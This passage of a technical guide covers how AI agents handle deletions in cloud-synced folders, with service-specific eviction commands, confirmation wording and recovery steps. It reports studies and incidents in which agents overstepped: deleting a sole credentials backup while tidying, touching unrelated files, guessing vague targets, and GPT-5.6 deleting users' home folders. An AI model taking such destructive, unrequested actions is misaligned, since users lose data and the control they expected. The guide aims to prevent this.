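print("same content:", after.content_hash == dropbox_hash(local_path))
```

Both comparisons are useful, because either one alone can mislead:

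| New revision | Same content | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The edit reached the cloud |
| No | No | The edit hasn't arrived: the client is stopped or slow, or the local file is a stale copy |
| Yes | No | Someone else changed the cloud file, or the local file changed again after the upload |
| No | Yes | The agent's edit didn't change the file's content |

In the second case, the agent should check the client's status and wait before trying again, because a large file can take a long time to upload. In the third, it should look for a conflict copy and compare the texts before saving anything else.

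Hashes don't work for Google's own documents and are unreliable for Office files in SharePoint, so the agent has to look for the changed text instead. It should check for a specific change, such as the new travel figure in a budget, because a document can open normally and still be the old version. The browser also needs to be online, since Google Docs can work offline and may then show text that the server doesn't have.

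An agent without access to the website or the API can ask the user to check. The request should name the document and what to look for: "Please open the budget on your phone and tell me whether the travel figure is 4,200." Until someone has checked, the agent should report only that it saved the change on this computer.

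## What a user means by "delete the local copies", and when to ask

People often ask for one operation when they need another, so an agent can pick the right file, check the result in the cloud and still do something the user never wanted. In the forum thread *Deleting files from PC without losing them on Onedrive*, which has had about 271,000 views, a user wanted to free space on a small disk but had found that deleting files from the PC also deleted them from the cloud. One reply claimed that unlinking the PC was the only way to prevent this. Two others recommended a menu command, "Clear Space" or "Free up space", that removes only the downloaded copy. 263 people marked the first reply as helpful, although it is wrong for anyone who has Files On-Demand.

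In *I deleted files from the desktop app*, feliks PROLAND described trying to free space on a full disk. The user turned Dropbox off, deleted all the downloaded files, turned Dropbox on again and only then changed the setting to online-only. The files disappeared from the Dropbox server too. An agent given this request would have had to notice that the user misunderstood what deletion does.

### Five requests and the operations behind them

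The table assumes that the files are in a sync root and have finished uploading. The aims are the likely ones, not certain ones.

| Request | Likely aim | Operation that serves it | What a literal reading would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free up space" | More room on the disk, with every file still available | Evict large files | `rm` on the largest files |
| "Delete the local copies" | The same, for particular files | Evict those files | `rm` on those files |
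| "Clean up my desktop" | Fewer items in view, with nothing important lost | Sort the items into folders on the desktop | `rm` on the clutter, or `mv` to a folder elsewhere |
| "Remove this from my laptop" | The file gone from one computer and kept elsewhere | Exclude its folder from sync on that laptop, or evict the file | `rm` on the file |
| "Delete this file" | The file gone everywhere | Delete it in a way that leaves a recoverable copy in the service's recycle bin | `rm` on the file |

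The word "local" in "delete the local copies" limits the request to one computer and implies that other copies will survive. Running `rm` in a sync root doesn't follow even the literal request, because the deletion spreads beyond that computer.

"Free up space" can refer to the disk or to the cloud account. Evicting local copies frees space on the disk but not in the account, where the user has to delete files or move them out. The person who emptied a OneDrive folder in 2024 after getting storage notices had a full account. An agent can check the disk, and if it has plenty of room, the agent should ask which kind of space the user means.

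When a user says "remove this from my laptop", the right action depends on the reason. If the disk is full, eviction is enough. If the user is about to lend the laptop to someone, excluding the folder or unlinking the account is better, where the service allows it, because eviction leaves the file's name visible and the borrower could open the file with a double click.

Moving files out of the sync root removes their cloud copies, so the safest way to tidy a synced desktop is to sort the files into subfolders on it. The new arrangement also appears on the user's other computers.

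A user who says "delete this file" usually wants the file deleted. The exceptions are when other people use the file and when the user wrongly believes it is a spare copy.

### Five rules for acting on an unclear request

An agent could follow one of five rules: follow the literal words, infer the user's aim and act on it, always ask, choose the most reversible action that meets the aim, or ask only when the possible readings differ in what the user would lose. The next table applies these rules to downloaded files in a private OneDrive folder, leaving out "always ask" because it would produce a question in every row.

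| Request | Literal words | Inferred aim | Most reversible action | Ask if the losses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free up space" | Deletes large files everywhere | Evicts large files | Evicts large files | Evicts them if the disk is full; otherwise asks |
| "Delete the local copies" | Deletes them everywhere | Evicts them | Evicts them | Evicts them, because "local" excludes the other reading |
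| "Clean up my desktop" | Deletes the clutter everywhere | Sorts the files and deletes apparent junk | Sorts the files and deletes nothing | Sorts the files, then asks about apparent junk |
| "Remove this from my laptop" | Deletes it everywhere | Excludes its folder from sync | Evicts it | Asks whether the cloud copy should stay |
| "Delete this file" | Deletes it everywhere | Deletes it everywhere | Deletes it everywhere, through the recycle bin | Deletes it everywhere |

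An agent that follows the user's literal words is predictable. This suits a user who understands the sync client, says "delete this file", and would be annoyed if the agent second-guessed them. But users who misunderstand sync get the result they were trying to avoid. Even an agent that follows this rule has to interpret requests like "free up space" and "clean up my desktop", because they state a goal but not an operation.

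An agent that infers what the user wants does well with "delete the local copies", because one reading is much more likely than the others. Its mistakes are harder to catch, because the user finds out what the agent inferred only by seeing the result. On a cluttered desktop, for example, an agent might decide that a folder of old screenshots is junk when the user is keeping them as evidence in a dispute.

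Asking before every deletion protects users whose request would destroy something irreplaceable, but it slows down every harmless request, and frequent prompts train people to approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

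A controlled study in the same post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

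Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may be objecting to poor plans more than to dangerous ones, but the difference from the rejection rate for individual commands suggests that people think harder about one question covering a whole operation than about a series of commands. This is a reason for an agent clearing 200 files from a disk to ask about them all at once rather than one by one.

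Choosing the most reversible action works best when eviction would meet the user's aim, because the user can undo an eviction by opening the file. The rule is weaker when the user wants the file to be unrecoverable, as with a scan of someone else's passport. It can also lead an agent to move a synced file to the computer's Trash, which looks reversible from that computer. But the sync client still removes the file from the cloud folder, and colleagues lose access to it until the user restores it.

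If an agent asks only when the possible readings of a request would lose different data, it will ask few questions, and only about choices that matter. "Remove this from my laptop" is a good example of when to ask, because one reading keeps the cloud copy and the other destroys it. But the agent has to know what would be lost under each reading. If it hasn't noticed that the file is in a synced folder, it will treat eviction and deletion as the same and won't ask.

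The last two rules work well together. The agent can first do whatever is easy to undo and fits every plausible reading of the request, such as sorting a desktop into folders. It then needs to ask only about steps that would remove something from the cloud, another device or another person, unless the user has clearly asked for that.

### What experiments show about agents and unclear requests

No published experiment seems to test these requests in a synced folder. Several experiments from 2026 test agents on ambiguous or destructive tasks in other settings, and their results conflict on whether agents become more careful when an action can't be undone.

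*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one pair of scenarios, the user asks for a clean-up of generated files in the Downloads folder. The proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash, which keeps it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Across the pairs that varied reversibility, models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model.

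Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that agents were barely more cautious when a mistake could do more damage. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software maintenance requests, such as deleting old branches or clearing a build cache. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of agent and model ran all 2,208 requests with confirmation prompts turned off. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was small and 64.0% when it was large.

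The studies' designs may explain much of the difference. Pochampally's models judged proposed actions, while the agents in Ji and colleagues' study had to carry out the tasks. When Pochampally gave 48 of the scenarios to the same models as tasks with simulated tools, every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. The experiment doesn't identify the cause because the two settings differed in several ways, but an agent's answer to "would you ask first?" is poor evidence of what it will do.

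Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but they also made most of their mistakes then. Ji and colleagues counted a run as a safe success if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9% with a fully identified target to 8.6% with the vaguest one, and the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Depending on the agent, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs with an action crossed at least one boundary, which was 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

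Ji and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas greater danger doesn't leave any information missing from the request. This is a problem for synced folders, because "Delete the local copies in Projects" identifies which files to delete, but the agent doesn't know what deleting them will do. The agents in the study rarely asked about consequences.

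Ordinary tidying requests can also lead agents to delete files the user needs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four agent products on 500 harmless requests that left room for the agent to do too much. One request was to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two obvious junk files and `.env.old`, the only backup of some production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks.

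Agents overstepped less often when told what the user had agreed to. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. The researchers had chosen these scenarios by hand, and for another model the effect shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in a broader, randomised set.

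The software around the model mattered more. On the main set of scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. The tests ran with permission checks disabled, so the Claude Code figure doesn't apply to users who review every permission prompt. Another comparison found that one model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another open-source agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier because it gives the model a dedicated tool for it.

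The most useful finding for a user may be that models follow written rules well. Pochampally tested three models on cases where a written policy settled whether to act or ask, and their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%. The cases were synthetic and didn't involve sync clients. Still, a rule in the agent's standing instructions is cheap and seems more reliable than expecting the agent to weigh the consequences unprompted. For example:

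```
In a synced folder, free disk space by evicting files, not deleting them.
Ask before you delete a file, or move it out of the folder, if I haven't
named it or if other people use it.
```

### What makes a confirmation informed

Permission covers only what the person understood they were agreeing to. Someone who lets an agent delete "temporary files" is probably picturing disposable data on one computer. If the files are in a sync root, the command also deletes their cloud originals. Nobody mentioned those, so the permission doesn't cover them. Similarly, Nick Davidov's permission to delete temporary Office files didn't cover his wife's photographs.

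A useful question states what will happen, how many files it affects, and which other devices or people will lose them. Suppose Ana has asked an agent to free up space, and it has found a folder of old video exports in OneDrive. This is a poor confirmation message:

> Delete 214 temporary files to free up space?

The number is right, but "temporary" is the agent's own guess, and nothing in the message tells Ana that the files are in OneDrive. She would probably approve it, and her approval would mean very little. A better message is:

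> The 214 video exports in "Old projects" take up 38 GB on this laptop and are also in OneDrive. Deleting them would also remove them from OneDrive and your office PC, and Ben and Carla would lose the 12 you share with them. I can remove only the downloaded copies from this laptop, which frees the same 38 GB and keeps every file online. Shall I do that?

Ana can now answer without knowing how OneDrive works. If she replies that she wants the exports gone everywhere, she has chosen that knowing that Ben and Carla share the folder. The agent should base the 38 GB figure on disk usage rather than the files' nominal sizes. If it can't find out who shares the folder, it should say so in the message.

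The message also ends by proposing a single action, so a plain "yes" is a complete answer. In Pochampally's experiment, a model that stopped to ask something always got the reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then carried out the action in 97.5% of cases if it had simply asked permission, 65.0% if it had offered an alternative, and 33.3% if it had asked about timing. If an agent asks "Should I delete these or just remove the downloads?" and the user replies "yes", the agent still doesn't know which option the user wants and should ask again.

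An agent can also carry permission over from one task to another. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to delete a to-do file. The agent warns that the deletion is permanent, and the user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saves a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts. If it later applied that note to a shared OneDrive folder, it would be treating an impatient remark about one small file as permission to delete other people's work. A saved preference like this should record which files and which operation the user meant.

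Users also grant broad permissions deliberately. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. `rm` is a shell command, so many of these users may have approved future deletions while thinking about something else.

### What developers specify and build

Cowork asks for permission before permanently deleting files, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says this prompt doesn't cover computer use. In computer use, Claude clicks and types in the user's applications and can reach files outside the folders the user has connected. In a mode called "Skip all approvals", nothing checks Claude's actions. The guide recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files, but it doesn't mention synced folders.

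The word "permanently" may leave a gap there. Moving a file out of a sync root removes the cloud copy, but on the computer it is a move rather than a deletion. Anthropic's permissions guide for its Chrome extension also lists permanent deletion among the actions Claude can't take. An ordinary deletion on the OneDrive website may not count as permanent because the file goes to a recycle bin, but OneDrive then removes the file from the user's computers too. Neither guide explains how Anthropic treats these cases.

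According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user, now asks before running `rm -rf` on a variable it can't resolve from context. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) dates the release to about 7–8 July 2026.

The change addresses the kind of fault that deleted part of the Mythic Society's archive on 19 July, after the release, when an empty variable widened a deletion to the whole file system. Asking first lets the user check what the variable contains. The new question wouldn't appear for `rm -rf ~/OneDrive/Projects`, because that path contains no unknown variable. The danger there comes from the sync client.

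The same release fixed a Windows bug where removing one of Claude Code's working folders could delete files outside it if the folder contained a junction or symbolic link. Another change adds a statement to background task notifications that no human has replied, so the agent doesn't act on an approval nobody gave.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Its check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the study with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4%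 of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between users could explain part of the gap.

Before a Git command that might discard unsaved work, the check receives the repository's current status, so it can take into account what would be lost. Anthropic describes nothing similar for sync clients, but a tool could look up the sync root before any deletion and pass the result to the check.

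The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases, when users had given it full access without a sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. OneDrive, Dropbox and iCloud Drive normally keep their folders inside the home folder, so a running sync client could have deleted the cloud copies too.

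OpenAI said it would update its documentation, steer users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards. The GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, has sections on avoiding accidental data destruction and on asking for confirmation during computer use. OpenAI claims that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings. That is the company's own assessment, and it doesn't show how Astra would interpret "delete the local copies" in a OneDrive folder.

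## How to remove local data without deleting the original

When a user wants to free disk space but keep every file, the agent should evict the files rather than delete them. `rm` works the same way in every folder, but each service has its own way to evict files. Some have no command for it, so the user has to do it in the app.

### The order of steps

1. Confirm that uploads are complete. A file that hasn't uploaded has no cloud copy, or only an outdated one.
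2. List what the operation will affect: how many files, how much disk space they really occupy, and which ones the user has pinned.
3. Evict one small file with the service's own method.
4. Find that file on the service's website or through its API, then open it on the computer to confirm that it downloads again.
5. Evict the rest in batches, largest files first, and count the placeholders after each batch.
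6. Compare the drive's free space with the figure from before the first batch.

Status icons are enough for the first step when there are only a few files. In Google Drive, a file keeps its "not uploaded" icon while syncing is paused, according to Google's *Drive for desktop cheat sheet*, so waiting for the icon to change may not help.

For thousands of files, `rclone check` can compare a local folder with the cloud without changing either. It needs a connection to the user's account, here called `onedrive`:

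```
rclone check "C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Archive" onedrive:Archive --one-way --match uploaded.txt --missing-on-dst waiting.txt --differ different.txt
```

The first output file lists the files whose content matches the cloud, and only those are ready for eviction. The command reads every local file, so the agent should leave out any placeholders.

### Methods for each service

| Service and system | Method in the app | Command | How to check the result |
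|---|---|---|---|
| OneDrive on Windows | "Free up space" | `attrib -p +u` | The file has a recall flag and a "Size on disk" near zero |
| OneDrive on a Mac | "Free up space" | OneDrive's own `/unpin` | `ls -lO` shows `dataless` |
| iCloud Drive | "Remove Download" in the Finder | No dependable built-in command; a short Swift script can do it | `ls -lO` shows `dataless` |
| Dropbox on Windows or a Mac | "Make online-only", or selective sync for a folder | None documented | The file has a cloud icon, or the excluded folder is still on the website |
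| Google Drive, streaming | Remove offline access | None documented | The file is no longer listed under "Offline Files", and free space has risen |
| Google Drive, mirroring | Switch all of My Drive to streaming | None | The files are on the virtual drive and the old folder is gone |

### OneDrive

On Windows, an agent requests eviction by changing a file's flags:

```
attrib -p +u "C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Archive\site-visit.mp4"
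```

Petri's *Managing OneDrive Files On Demand in The Windows 10 Fall Creators Update* explains that `-p` removes the pinned flag and `+u` sets the unpinned one. Using `-p` alone leaves the content on the disk. For a whole folder, the path can end in `\*`, followed by `/s /d` to include subfolders. Clearing a folder this way also unpins anything the user had chosen to keep offline. PowerShell Gallery's script uses the same form with the opposite flags to keep a folder downloaded.

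`attrib` changes only the flags. The OneDrive client removes the local content afterwards, so it has to be running and signed in to the right account. Otherwise, the command can succeed without freeing any space.

*How to remove files from local computer but not one drive* (NC, 2026) describes a disk that stayed full after the user chose "Free up space", restarted the computer and relinked OneDrive. One reply suggested the folder belonged to a school account that wasn't signed in. A Microsoft moderator suspected Windows was misreporting the folder's size, and advised checking "Size on disk" rather than "Size". NC didn't confirm either explanation, but an agent can test both.

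On a Mac, Microsoft provides a command inside the OneDrive application and instructs users to quit OneDrive before running it:

```
/Applications/OneDrive.App/Contents/MacOS/OneDrive /unpin "$HOME/Library/CloudStorage/OneDrive-Contoso/Archive/site-visit.mp4"
```

Adding `/r` applies the command to everything in a folder, and `/getpin` shows a file's current state. johncwelch (2022) complained that the related pinning command was useless for automation because OneDrive had to quit and restart every time, so running one command on a folder is more practical than running thousands on single files. Uploads have to finish before the agent quits OneDrive, and OneDrive should be running again before the agent checks the result. Testing one file first matters more than usual because Microsoft is replacing the Mac sync engine.

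### iCloud Drive and other File Provider folders

In macOS Sonoma and later, users can evict iCloud files only if Optimize Mac Storage is on. Before Sonoma, the setting made little difference, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *iCloud Drive in Sonoma* (2024). Turning it on also lets macOS evict other files automatically, so the agent should ask the user first. In macOS Sequoia, users can pin particular files with "Keep Downloaded". The Eclectic Light Company's *Sequoia introduces pinning to iCloud Drive* (2024) explains that neither the user nor macOS can evict pinned files until the user unpins them.

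The Finder's "Remove Download" is the supported method. Older guides recommend two Terminal commands, but neither is now dependable. luckman212 reported on a Mac forum that `fileproviderctl evict`, which worked in macOS 14.3, was missing from test versions of 14.4. Reports on `brctl evict` conflict. icanhasjonas (2026) states in *icloud-tools* that Apple removed it in Sonoma. But in *iCloud Drive*, a thread on Apple's forum, a user of the later macOS 15.4 could apparently still run it, although it failed with an error on a 92 GB Photos library.

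Apple does still offer programmers a function for evicting iCloud files. The Apple engineer Ziqiao Chen recommends it in *handling files offloaded to iCloud?*, and a Swift script of three lines can call it:

```
import Foundation
let url = URL(fileURLWithPath: CommandLine.arguments[1])
try FileManager.default.evictUbiquitousItem(at: url)
```

If the script is saved as `evict.swift`, `swift evict.swift "/path/to/file"` evicts one file and prints an error if it can't. icloud-tools uses the same function and can also preview an eviction with `icloud evict --dry-run -r`. The tool was new in April 2026 and had no visible users, so an agent shouldn't install it without asking.

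These methods cover only iCloud. In *OSX terminal commands "brctl evict" and "brctl download"*, a user of the cloud storage service Box found that `brctl evict` rejected a Box folder, but the Finder's "Remove Download" worked. For other File Provider folders, including Dropbox's, an agent that has no command from the service for removing local data should ask the user to do it in the Finder.

Eviction can have side effects on a Mac. Chen was replying to a developer whose app did clean-up work whenever a user deleted a document. The app had started doing the same work when macOS evicted a document, because its file monitor reported the eviction as a deletion. The Eclectic Light Company also warned in March 2024 that evicting a document in Sonoma permanently removed its saved versions, the earlier drafts that macOS keeps on the disk. An agent should not evict a document whose history matters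 unless a test shows that the user's version of macOS preserves that history.

### Dropbox

Dropbox's instructions, updated in October 2025, describe two ways to make files online-only. The user can right-click a file or folder and choose "Make online-only", or open the "Manage hard drive space" tool, which sorts files by size and date. The tool then shows how much space it has freed. Dropbox gives no command for either method, so an agent that works only in a shell should send the user a list of the folders to select.

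On Linux, the user changes selective sync with the command `dropbox exclude add`, followed by the folder's path. On Windows and Macs, the setting is in the app's preferences.

According to the same instructions, deleting an online-only file deletes it everywhere the user has Dropbox. An agent therefore can't clean up after an eviction by deleting the remaining placeholders.

### Google Drive

In streaming mode, the user removes offline access from a file or folder. On a Mac, the right-click menu has "Make available online only", according to St. Olaf and Carleton's *Google Drive for Desktop*. On Windows, the choice is under "Offline access". In 2022, Google added an "Offline Files" screen to its settings menu, where users can see how much space the files take up and unpin them.

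Marking a file as online-only may not free disk space immediately. In *Why doesn't GoogleDrive save local storage with file status "onine only"?*, Kang had marked files as online-only, but they still took up disk space. Another user guessed that Drive caches any file it predicts the user will open again soon. A respondent recommended two settings: `ContentCacheMaxKbytes`, which limits the cache's size, and `MinFreeDiskSpaceKBytes`, which reserves free space on the disk.

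Some users delete the cache by hand. The blog post *Google Drive clear cache* gives an `rm -rf` command for this, with a warning that files waiting to upload may be lost. An agent should use the cache settings instead.

Google Drive keeps every mirrored file on the disk and can't replace one with a placeholder. While mirroring continues, the only way to remove a single file's local data is to delete the file, which also deletes the cloud copy.

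The alternative is to let all uploads finish, switch all of My Drive to streaming, close Drive for desktop, and then delete the old mirrored folder. This is one of the few cases where `rm -r` is the right command. Folders under "Folders from your computer" can't stream, so switching doesn't free any space there.

### Safeguards and their limits

When macOS can't evict a File Provider item because it has unsynced changes, the attempt fails with the error described in Apple's *NSFileProviderError.Code.unsyncedEdits*. One such file can also keep a whole folder from being evicted, since Apple has a separate error for a folder that contains items it can't evict. An agent should therefore check each result rather than assume a folder command worked.

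This protection applies only to eviction, so `rm` removes an unsynced file without warning. It also depends on the sync client correctly reporting to macOS which files have been uploaded. In *NSFileProviderReplicatedExtension*, a developer describes a client that accepts new files immediately, uploads them later in batches, and marks them as not uploaded until then. If a client failed to mark them correctly, macOS might treat them as safe to evict.

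Removing the whole account is even riskier. In *Why are unsynchronised File Provider files not moved to Trash*, another developer reports that files waiting to upload were lost when someone deleted the provider's volume in the Finder.

Microsoft's instructions for `attrib` don't mention a similar refusal for OneDrive on Windows, so the agent should select only files that it has matched to copies in the cloud.

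Pausing sync before deleting files only postpones their deletion from the cloud, and it can make checking the cloud copy misleading. Suppose an agent pauses Dropbox, runs `rm` on 40 GB of files and then checks the Dropbox website. The files are still there and the disk has 40 GB more free space, so the agent reports success. When the client resumes syncing, it deletes the files from the cloud. Checking the cloud copy is useful only while the client is running and has finished syncing.

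Moving files to an external disk is no safer if it takes them out of the sync root. If the user does want them gone from both the computer and the cloud, the agent should copy them first and compare hashes:

```
rclone copy "C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Archive" "E:\Archive"
rclone check "C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Archive" "E:\Archive" --one-way
```

Copying a placeholder downloads the full file, so the agent may have to copy in several smaller batches if the local disk is nearly full. If the check finds no differences, the agent can ask Ana for permission to delete the originals. Before she agrees, she should know that the external disk will hold the only copy once the retention period ends.

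### Freeing 50 GB from a 60 GB folder

Suppose Ana needs 50 GB of free space on her Windows laptop. All 12,000 files in her private OneDrive folder, `Archive`, are downloaded and take up 60 GB. She wants to keep them all.

The agent runs `rclone check` and finds that 300 new files, 4 GB in total, haven't uploaded yet. It leaves them alone. Another 200 files are pinned, so Ana presumably wants them offline. The other 11,500 files take up 54 GB, which is enough. The agent lists them from largest to smallest:

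```
$root = 'C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Archive'
$files = Get-Content uploaded.txt -Encoding UTF8 |
    ForEach-Object { Get-Item -LiteralPath (Join-Path $root $_) -Force } |
    Where-Object { -not ([int]$_.Attributes -band 0x80000) } |
    Sort-Object Length -Descending
```

It evicts one small PDF, finds it on the OneDrive website, and opens it to confirm that it downloads again. Then it evicts the 500 largest files, waits for OneDrive to finish, and counts how many have become placeholders:

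```
$batch = $files[0..499]
$batch | ForEach-Object { attrib -p +u $_.FullName }

# After OneDrive has finished:
($batch | Where-Object {
    $_.Refresh(); [int]$_.Attributes -band 0x400000 }).Count
```

The count should be 500. If it is lower, the agent finds out why before starting another batch.

| Step | Files | Size | Total space freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder at the start | 12,000 | 60 GB | 0 |
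| Left alone because they haven't uploaded | 300 | 4 GB | 0 |
| Left alone because Ana pinned them | 200 | 2 GB | 0 |
| Available to evict | 11,500 | 54 GB | 0 |
| Test file, evicted and downloaded again | 1 | 400 KB | 0 |
| First batch | 500 | 30 GB | 30 GB |
| Second batch | 2,000 | 16 GB | 46 GB |
| Third batch | 2,500 | 4.3 GB | 50.3 GB |
| Still on the disk at the end | 7,000 | 9.7 GB | 50.3 GB |

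The agent stops after the third batch because Ana has the space she needs. Evicting the 6,500 smallest eligible files would free only another 3.7 GB, and she would then need a connection to open any of them. To confirm the total, the agent compares `(Get-PSDrive C).Free` with its value from before the first batch. Other programs also use the disk, so the two figures may not differ by exactly 50.3 GB.

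Running `rm -rf` on the folder would have freed 60 GB within minutes, which might have looked like a better result. The next table compares the outcomes after OneDrive syncs.

| Method | Freed on the laptop | Files still in the OneDrive folder online | Files with no copy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evicting 5,000 files | 50.3 GB | 11,700, then 12,000 after the uploads finish | None |
| `rm -rf` | 60 GB | None; 11,700 are in the online recycle bin | 300 |
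| Pausing OneDrive, running `rm -rf`, then resuming | 60 GB | None; 11,700 are in the online recycle bin | 300 |
| Moving the folder to an external disk | 60 GB | None | None; the external disk has all 12,000 |

The 300 new files are the worst loss, because OneDrive never received them and `rm` bypasses the computer's Recycle Bin. Ana could recover them only if a separate backup included them.

### A working folder outside every sync root

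An agent that creates or edits files can work in a separate, unsynced folder, such as `C:\AgentWork` on Windows or `~/AgentWork` on a Mac, where the user lets it change or delete anything. Documents and Desktop are poor choices because OneDrive or iCloud Drive may sync them. The agent should still check whether a sync client is syncing the folder, since a user can add any folder to Google Drive or Syncthing.

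The work then has three stages:

1. The agent copies the files it needs into the working folder and records each original's cloud revision.
2. It does all of its editing, testing and cleaning up there.
3. When the user approves the result, it copies only the finished files into the sync root and checks that they have reached the cloud.

If the original's revision has changed by the last stage, the agent should save its version under a new name or merge the changes.

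The agent also has to use a command that copies without deleting. `rclone sync` and `robocopy /MIR` make the destination match the source, so using either to copy three finished files into a folder of 12,000 would delete everything else in that folder. OneDrive would then delete the same files from the cloud. `rclone copy` and `Copy-Item` leave the other files alone, but both can overwrite a file with the same name.

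Working this way uses extra disk space because every input exists twice. The files in the working folder have no cloud copy or online version history until the agent publishes them, so a disk failure could destroy a day's work. Colleagues can't see the work in progress, and the user can't open it from a phone. If someone forgets to publish, the team keeps using the old document.

The separate folder protects the originals only if the agent can't reach them by accident. An agent with access to the whole home folder can still run a faulty command on OneDrive from `C:\AgentWork`. Giving a sandboxed agent access to only the working folder prevents this, but the user or a separate script then has to copy files in and out. Using a separate folder also doesn't free space in a folder that is already synced, so that still requires eviction.

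## How to check for a spread deletion and undo it

If an agent has already deleted files in a sync root, the user can often get them back, because the client's deletion normally puts the cloud copies in the service's own recycle bin. Some other copies may last only until the next sync, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the agent and any command or scheduled job it started.
2. Disconnect the computer from the network, and keep offline any other device that hasn't synced since the deletion.
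3. Record which files are missing, where they were and when the deletion happened.
4. Look in the bin on the service's website, using a phone or another computer that doesn't sync the folder.
5. Restore the files.
6. Compare their number and content with the record.

### Before restoring anything

Disconnecting from the network is more reliable than quitting the sync client, since the user who closed Dropbox before running `rm` found that the deletions reached the cloud anyway. Disconnecting also cuts off an agent whose model runs on a remote server, but a command that has already started will keep running unless the user stops it.

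Any deletions still queued will go to the cloud when the computer reconnects. Before then, the user can download the surviving files from the website to a folder that doesn't sync. If OneDrive is showing its prompt about a large deletion, clicking "Keep" cancels the deletion. According to Kai-H, OneDrive then typically downloads anything that was about to disappear from the computer.

A second computer that has been off since before the deletion may still have the files. The user should disable its network connection before OneDrive or Dropbox can start, then copy the files to an external drive. This works only for files that were downloaded to that computer. Ask Leo!'s *How Files On-Demand Affect Recovering OneDrive Files* describes a reader who had deleted files from OneDrive and tried to copy them from a PC that had been offline for over a year. Copying failed with error 0x8007016A because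 the files, each with a grey X on its icon, were placeholders with no content.

The agent's command log is the best starting point for the record. The bin on the website shows which deletions reached the service, and Google Drive has an activity panel. OneDrive's logs on Windows are in `AppData\Local\Microsoft\OneDrive\logs`, but Kai-H warns that many are in a binary format that people can't read directly. The agent should save its record to another disk, because new data could overwrite deleted files that never reached the cloud.

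Disk recovery software is the first choice only for those files. For everything else, the cloud bin is quicker and has intact files, as it did for Nick Davidov's photographs. In several of the reported cases, recovery tools returned files full of zeros.

### The local bin and the cloud bin

The operating system manages the computer's Recycle Bin or Trash, and the sync service manages the bin on its website. A file can be in both, one or neither. The table describes OneDrive, but the other services' bins are also separate from the computer's.

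| What happened | Computer's bin | Bin on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted a downloaded file in the file manager | Yes | Yes |
| An agent deleted a downloaded file with `rm` | No | Yes |
| Someone deleted a placeholder | No | Yes |
| Someone deleted the file on the website or another device | No, since May 2026 | Yes |
| An agent used `rm` on a file that had never uploaded | No | No |

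An empty Trash therefore doesn't mean the files are gone. The first row is less certain on a Mac. A reader's comment on TidBITS's *Bad Apple #5* describes a OneDrive warning that a file deleted in the Finder will go only to OneDrive's bin. But Microsoft's *MC1269861* (2026) tells administrators that files deleted locally continue to appear in the Trash, so a Mac user should check both the Trash and OneDrive's bin.

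When a file is in both bins, restoring it from the website is usually better. If the user restores it from the local bin after the deletion has synced, the client will probably upload it as a new file, which could lose its sharing links and earlier versions. Restoring it from both bins could also create duplicates.

### How long each service keeps deleted files

| Service and plan | Retention window | Exceptions |
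|---|---|---|
| OneDrive, personal | 30 days | None after permanent deletion |
| OneDrive, work or school | Up to 93 days | An administrator can change it |
| iCloud Drive | 30 days | None after permanent deletion |
| Google Drive | 30 days | Google or an administrator may be able to recover files for another 25 days |
| Dropbox Basic, Plus and Family | 30 days | An add-on can extend it |
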